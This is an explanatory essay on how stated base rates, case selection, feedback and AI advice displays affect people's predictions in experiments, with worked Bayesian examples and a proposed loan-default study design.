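Participants knew that half of the cells in each phase were blasts and that the AI was about 94% accurate. Three groups of 100 saw the same AI's predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy. The second saw corrected probabilities, most of which were below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

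Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration loss fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the last, while the other two groups' losses changed little. Participants in all three groups initially gave estimates that were too close to 0% or 100%, and the cautious AI seems to have made its group's estimates less extreme.

Participants did not learn which cells deserved more caution. The share of cells they classified correctly rose from roughly 70% by about 3 to 4 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between the groups. After a correction for each person's general tendency to give extreme estimates, the estimates of people who had seen probabilities were no more informative than those of people who had seen only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

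The study had no group that continued to see true outcomes in the second phase, so it doesn't show that AI predictions teach calibration better than outcomes do. It cites earlier research in which outcome feedback failed to improve calibration. Feedback greatly helped people predicting violent rearrest, but they made a different error from the people judging cells. Lin and colleagues' participants predicted rearrest far too often, which a run of outcomes can correct. The people judging cells already knew how common blasts were, and their estimates were too extreme in both directions.

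Using AI predictions in place of outcomes can also teach people the wrong base rate, though this problem doesn't show up at the base rate of 50%. Suppose an AI is right on 94% of positive cases and 94% of negative ones. When half of the cases are positive, it labels half of all cases positive. When 11% are positive, it labels 16% positive, because there are many more negative cases for it to get wrong. When 5% are positive, it labels 10% positive, so people who treat its predictions as outcomes would learn a base rate twice as high as the true one.

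Showing cautious probabilities would cause a similar error. If an AI's display halves the logarithm of the odds, which moves every estimate towards 50%, an 11% risk appears as 26%. This caution helped people judging equal numbers of blast cells and other cells, but when an outcome is rare, it could lead people to think the outcome is much more common than it is.

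## What do stated base rates and the choice of cases do to an experiment?

Experimenters who study how people predict outcomes must decide what to tell participants about the base rate and what share of the cases they show should be positive. Either decision can hide base-rate neglect or produce errors that only look like it.

### What else happens when people read the base rate?

Hullman and colleagues' criterion for calling a decision biased gives experimenters a strong reason to state the base rate, but a few words in the instructions can change how people do the whole task.

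Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, had 84 students search displays for T shapes hidden among L shapes. Every display contained one or two targets. One group was told to expect "1 or 2 targets", and the other "0, 1, or 2". When a display had a single, faint target, the first group found it 83% of the time and the second 70%. In failed searches, the second group gave up after about 9 seconds and the first after about 14. Nobody received feedback on accuracy after the practice trials, and the gap lasted through all 297 searches. The researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

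A stated base rate could have several side effects, and the evidence for them is uneven.

People might anchor on a stated base rate, which means staying too close to it. Collins recounts a 1974 experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Any movement towards the wheel's number was a mistake because the number was irrelevant, whereas moving towards a relevant base rate is usually right. To show anchoring on a base rate, an experimenter therefore has to find that people stay near it even when the evidence is strong. Some people do copy the base rate in numerical problems, as 19% did in the first study by Pighin and colleagues. The experiments on recidivism don't show how many people do this with detailed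 case files, because Lin and colleagues told everyone the base rate.

People might also answer "no" to everything. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a 2021 experiment by Trueblood and colleagues. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed its data. Students classified pictures of white blood cells as blasts or other cells, and learned before each block what share would be blasts. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the blasts, so they were far from answering "no" every time. Lin and colleagues' participants, who also knew the base rate, predicted violent rearrest far too often when they received no feedback.

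Another possibility is that people ration their answers. Someone who reads that 15% of 40 borrowers defaulted may aim for six "yes" answers and then stop. This would be a mistake, because the best number of "yes" answers depends on the evidence and on how harmful each kind of error is. Risk estimates, however, should average 15% across a representative set of cases. None of the experiments described so far tested for rationing. An experimenter could check whether people become less likely to say "yes" after they have said it often, and could explain to them that the 15% describes the pool from which a computer draws the cases. Forty random draws will usually contain between 2 and 10 defaults.

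Participants may also guess what the study is about from a prominent base rate. There is no direct evidence on this either, but Gigerenzer and colleagues found that it made little difference whether each person saw one base rate or several, which is mildly reassuring. It would be easy to ask participants at the end what they thought the researchers were testing.

Finally, stating the base rate gives participants knowledge that real users may lack. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, studied people who compare faces, as border guards do with passports. They did not tell participants how often the two faces belonged to different people, because guards would not know the exact figure. But when any base rate is unstated, a wrong answer could come from a reasonable guess about the rate.

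### Forty cases at 50% and at 10%

Many experimenters show equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as Marusich and colleagues did in their experiments on credit, income and student grades. The table compares this even split with a base rate of 10%, for a participant who judges 40 cases and correctly identifies 70% of the positive ones on average.

| | 50% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
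| Positive cases | 20 | 4 |
| Negative cases | 20 | 36 |
| Effect of one more miss on the share of positives found | 5 points | 25 points |
| Standard error of the share of positives found | 10 points | 23 points |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 50% | 90% |
| Correct estimate after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Estimate of someone who ignores the base rate | 75% | 75% |

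The balanced set gives a much more precise measure of how well people recognise positive cases. But it can't reveal base-rate neglect, because a person who ignores the base rate still gives the correct estimate. The realistic set exposes a 50-point error but has only four positive cases. The experimenter would need 200 cases to show each participant 20 positive ones at a base rate of 10%.

Recruiting more participants helps only if they see different cases. If everyone judges the same four cases, the results may depend on whether those four are easy. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their second experiment, in which 78 people each judged three blocks of 40 pairs of faces with advice from an AI. The faces belonged to different people in 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs, so the 5% block contained only two mismatches. The frequency of mismatches made no clear difference to accuracy,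 but two cases are too few to rule out a large effect.

Rare cases also make it hard to hold an AI's quality constant. The AI was wrong about three of the 40 pairs in every block, so it was always 92.5% accurate. But as mismatches became rarer, the share it recognised fell from 90% (18 of 20) in the first block to 75% (3 of 4) in the second and 50% (1 of 2) in the third.

A half-and-half mix of cases can be realistic. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), 66% of the moulds that participants inspected were faulty. The researchers say this could limit how well their results apply in practice, but add that a high rate might be normal if an AI passed on only the cases it was unsure about. An experiment should therefore match the base rate among the cases that reach a person.

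Adjusting results from a balanced set to a lower base rate assumes that people would answer in the same way if positive cases were rare, and research on visual search shows that they often don't. For example, if people recognise 70% of positive cases and wrongly flag 20% of negative ones, their "yes" answers are right 78% of the time in a balanced set. With a base rate of 10%, they would be right 28% of the time, but only if those two rates stayed the same.

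### Why do people miss rare targets?

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list later experiments that found the same pattern with baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving hazards.

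The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, looks like the opposite of base-rate neglect, in which people say "yes" too often when the base rate is low. The usual explanation is that people learn that targets are rare and demand more evidence before they say "yes". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

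Bayes' rule also requires more evidence when targets are rare. Suppose each image gives an observer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that targets look two standard deviations more suspicious than other images on average. An ideal observer who wants as many correct answers as possible would do the following:

| Share of images with a target | Likelihood ratio needed for a "yes" | Targets missed | False alarms |
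|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |

Missing half of the targets at a base rate of 10% can therefore be the best policy if both kinds of error are equally harmful, but it is a bad policy in cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the likelihood ratio needed to report a target at that base rate is 1 instead of 9, so the observer should answer as if half the images had targets. The low-prevalence effect is often a failure to allow for the harm of a miss, and people can show it even when they use the base rate correctly.

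They can even show it while giving the base rate too little weight. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for prizes. In one group, 20% of the images were blasts and people estimated the probability that each image was one. Counting estimates above 50% as "yes", they missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. The researchers then adjusted each person's probabilities to fit the true answers for images with known labels:

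adjusted log odds = α × original log odds + β

Here α corrects estimates that are too extreme or too cautious, and β corrects a general lean towards "yes" or "no". After this adjustment, misses rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. When 20% of cases are blasts, this reduces the share of wrong answers from about 18% to 14%. Although these people were already missing more than a third of the blasts, they would have been right more often if they had said "blast" less.

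People may miss targets for reasons unrelated to how they weigh evidence, such as ending a search before they have looked everywhere. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Such causes matter less when all the information about a borrower fits on one screen. Payment can help somewhat. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that how common a target was still affected people more than its reward did.

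### The cases with feedback teach their own base rate

Feedback after each case makes the low-prevalence effect larger, by about one standard deviation in Caruso and colleagues' analysis (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9). This fits the results for violent rearrest, where people who received feedback said "yes" less often and were more accurate. Recidivism researchers scored misses and false alarms equally, so they counted this shift as an improvement, but cancer researchers see it as a danger because they worry mainly about misses.

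The share of positives among the cases with feedback can affect judgements separately from the share in the whole task. In the DiagnosUs contests, users learned the true answer for about a third of the images. Epping and colleagues made blasts either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and always 20% of the images without it. Users in the 50% condition missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the images without feedback. The feedback may not be the only cause, because these users also saw a higher share of blasts overall (30% rather than 20%).

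Wolfe and colleagues used a similar method in 2007, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long runs of rare targets without feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only this one of the seven remedies they tried helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In an experiment on base-rate neglect, such a burst would be a mistake because it would teach participants the wrong base rate just before the test.

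### Rare cancers with an AI's messages

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested how people search for rare cancers with a simulated detection system. In four experiments, 152 students each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. They knew that cancers would be rare and that the system was sometimes wrong. It flagged 20 of the 30 mammograms with cancer and 90 of the 270 without.

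Students missed more cancers when the system had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms on healthy images that it had flagged. The difference in misses was larger when the system also marked the remaining images as "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" than when it left them unmarked. Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the system displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others.

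Students should respond somewhat differently to flagged and unflagged images, although Patterson and Kunar call the difference over-reliance. A flag appears on two-thirds of cancers and one-third of healthy images, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the probability of cancer from 10% to 18%, and its absence lowers the probability to 5%. An ideal reasoner would therefore need more evidence to report a cancer in an unflagged image. To measure over-reliance, the experimenters would have had to tell students how accurate the flags were and compare the size of the difference with what the flags justified.

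Students said "cancer" for 15% to 17% of the images on average, although only 10% contained one. Even when cancers are rare, people can miss some of them and still say "cancer" more often than the base rate.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong advice

Experimenters who study trust in AI face a similar shortage, because a good AI is rarely wrong. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, the AI was wrong about only 14 of 192 pairs of faces. One solution is to select equal numbers of right and wrong calls, as von Felten and colleagues did. The table shows the effect of this selection when the AI is 90% accurate.

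| | 40 cases drawn at random | 20 right and 20 wrong calls |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls | 36 | 20 |
| Wrong calls | 4 | 20 |
| Accuracy of someone who always follows the AI | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong calls that person accepts | 4 | 20 |

If the experimenter selects equal numbers of the AI's right and wrong calls, its accuracy among those cases is 50%, whatever participants have read about it. If the experimenter also balances right and wrong calls within the positive cases and within the negative cases, a positive call is equally common in both groups. A positive call then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the advice gives no information about the outcome.

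Participants who believe that the AI is 90% accurate have good reason to follow it, and the researcher will record 20 errors of over-reliance. If participants receive feedback, they will notice the AI's poor record and stop following it. This is sensible for the selected cases but would lead to worse decisions with the real system.

The selection lets researchers measure reactions to wrong advice as precisely as reactions to right advice, and a comparison between two displays can still be fair if everyone sees the same selection. But it cannot support a claim that people rely on the AI too much in general. Marusich and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was right about as often as on the full data, for example 76% of the time for credit. Each person then sees fewer wrong calls by the AI, so the study needs more people.

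### When the stated accuracy is false

Some experimenters misstate an AI's accuracy on purpose. Kokje and colleagues showed 94 participants advice from one AI that was right about 93% of the time, and labelled its accuracy "95%", "70%" or "unknown" in different blocks. Participants' accuracy did not differ clearly between the three labels. The experiment fairly tests the effect of a label, because each participant saw every label and the researchers varied which faces went with which label. However, it is a poor basis for concluding that people trusted the AI too little in the "70%" block, because they were responding to a false figure.

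The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which Collins also reviews, shows how a false figure can create an apparent bias. The researchers again gave the AI's accuracy as 85%, but it was about 60% in the main task. When the AI was wrong, people with it did worse than people without it, which the researchers attributed to anchoring. Collins points out that people with the AI also did better when it was right, and that overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

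Suppose that a participant is right 60% of the time without help and disagrees with the AI. If the two make independent errors and the AI is 85% accurate, the probability that the AI is right is

0.85 × 0.40 / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 79%

With a true accuracy of 60%, the AI has a 50% chance of being right when it and the participant disagree. A participant who believes the instructions should switch to the AI's answer in every disagreement, and will be wrong half the time. The false accuracy given in the instructions accounts for all of these mistakes.

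False statements can also damage later research. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, explains that experimental economists do not deceive participants, partly because people who suspect deception change their behaviour. Someone who doubts the stated accuracy may also doubt the stated base rate, and the experimenter will struggle to tell this doubt from neglect.

Experimenters can tell participants an AI's true accuracy rate even when it is low. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, some participants learned that the AI had been right about one of five sets of transcripts, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". The wording of a true rate can also affect how people respond to advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 students advice from an AI that made systematic errors in a medical task.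 Students who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. However, Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song that found no difference between such wordings. An experimenter would have to test separately whether "15 of 100 borrowers default" and "85 of 100 repay" lead to different estimates.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed, and found that both affected trust. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that stated and observed accuracy usually affected people's willingness to follow a model more than the model's displayed confidence did. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System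 and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain accuracy and found that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance.

### A design for predicting loan default

Suppose we want to know whether stating the base rate and showing outcomes help people predict loan defaults with an AI's advice. We have a large pool of past loans, 15% of which ended in default. The AI flags 80% of the loans that defaulted and 10% of those that borrowers repaid. Its error rates for the two groups, 20% and 10%, differ so that we can tell common mistakes apart.

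We randomly assign participants to four groups, which combine reading or not reading the base rate with seeing or not seeing outcomes in the opening block. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Everyone reads that a computer will draw their loans at random from the pool, and how often the AI flags each kind of loan. Two of the groups also read that 15 of every 100 loans in the pool defaulted.
2. Everyone estimates the risk of default for 40 loans without the AI. Two of the groups see the true outcome after each estimate.
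3. Everyone says how many of 100 further loans from the pool they expect to default.
4. In a test block of 40 new loans without feedback, everyone estimates the risk, sees whether the AI flagged the loan and gives a final estimate.

All the groups judge the opening loans, so practice alone cannot explain a difference between them. Because the question in step 3 could remind people to use the base rate, half of each group should answer it only after the test block. Each person gets a different set of loans, which keeps the results from depending on a few unusual defaults.

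For each loan in the test block, we choose one of the two estimates at random and pay one dollar minus its Brier score. Of 1,000 loans, the AI flags 120 that defaulted and 85 that did not, so 59% of flagged loans defaulted, compared with 4% of the others. The table shows what three people would answer if they used only the AI's calls and the base rate.

| Method | Estimate if flagged | Estimate if not flagged | Average Brier score |
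|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule from the base rate | 59% | 4% | 0.079 |
| Bayes' rule from even odds | 89% | 18% | 0.114 |
| 15% for every loan | 15% | 15% | 0.128 |

Someone who mistakes the AI's hit rate for the chance that a flag is right would answer 80% for flagged loans, which differs from all three. If we had shown equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans, the correct answer for a flagged loan would have been 89%. People who ignored the base rate completely would also have answered 89%, so we could not have told them apart from people who reasoned correctly.

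Participants also read about each borrower's income and debts, so the correct estimate for a single loan may differ from 59%. But if they accept the figures they were given, their estimates for flagged loans should still average about 59%.

The rational benchmark has to reflect what each group knew. We can simulate it with a program that receives the same instructions, AI calls and outcomes as each participant. For people who read the base rate, the program starts from 15%. For those who only saw outcomes, it estimates the base rate from the 40 loans each person saw, as in the previous section. Giving everyone exactly six defaults would make this benchmark the same for all of them, but it would also make the instruction about random draws false. For people who had neither source, the program can only start from their own answer in step 3.

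| Comparison | What a difference would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate stated or not, among people who saw no outcomes | Stating the base rate changes estimates | Whether people combine it with the evidence or copy it |
| Outcomes shown or not, among people who did not read the base rate | Seeing 40 outcomes changes estimates | Whether people learned the base rate, the value of the details or their own accuracy |
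| Each person's answer in step 3 and their average estimate before advice | The estimates do not fit the person's own belief about the base rate | Whether the person neglected the base rate or thought these loans were unusually risky |
| Final estimates and the simulated benchmark | People did not make full use of what they knew | Whether they misjudged the base rate, the AI or the file |
| Estimates before and after the AI's call | The advice changes people's minds | Whether the change is too large, if the AI and the person relied on the same details |

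We would check for copying by testing whether people give higher estimates to the loans that later defaulted. We would also want to know whether stating the base rate changes the effect of outcomes, since Esponda and colleagues found that people who knew the numbers learned less. That comparison needs many more participants.

The results would describe people who are paid small amounts to judge loans on a screen. Loan officers draw on experience from their own bank, where the default rate may be different, and they rarely learn what would have happened to applicants they turned down.

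This design also cannot measure how much weight people give the base rate, because every loan comes from the same pool. To measure this, we would add groups who judge loans from a second pool and know that its default rate is 40%. If the AI's error rates stay the same, the average estimate for flagged loans should rise from 59% in the first pool to 84% in the second. People who ignore the base rate would answer 89% for both pools.
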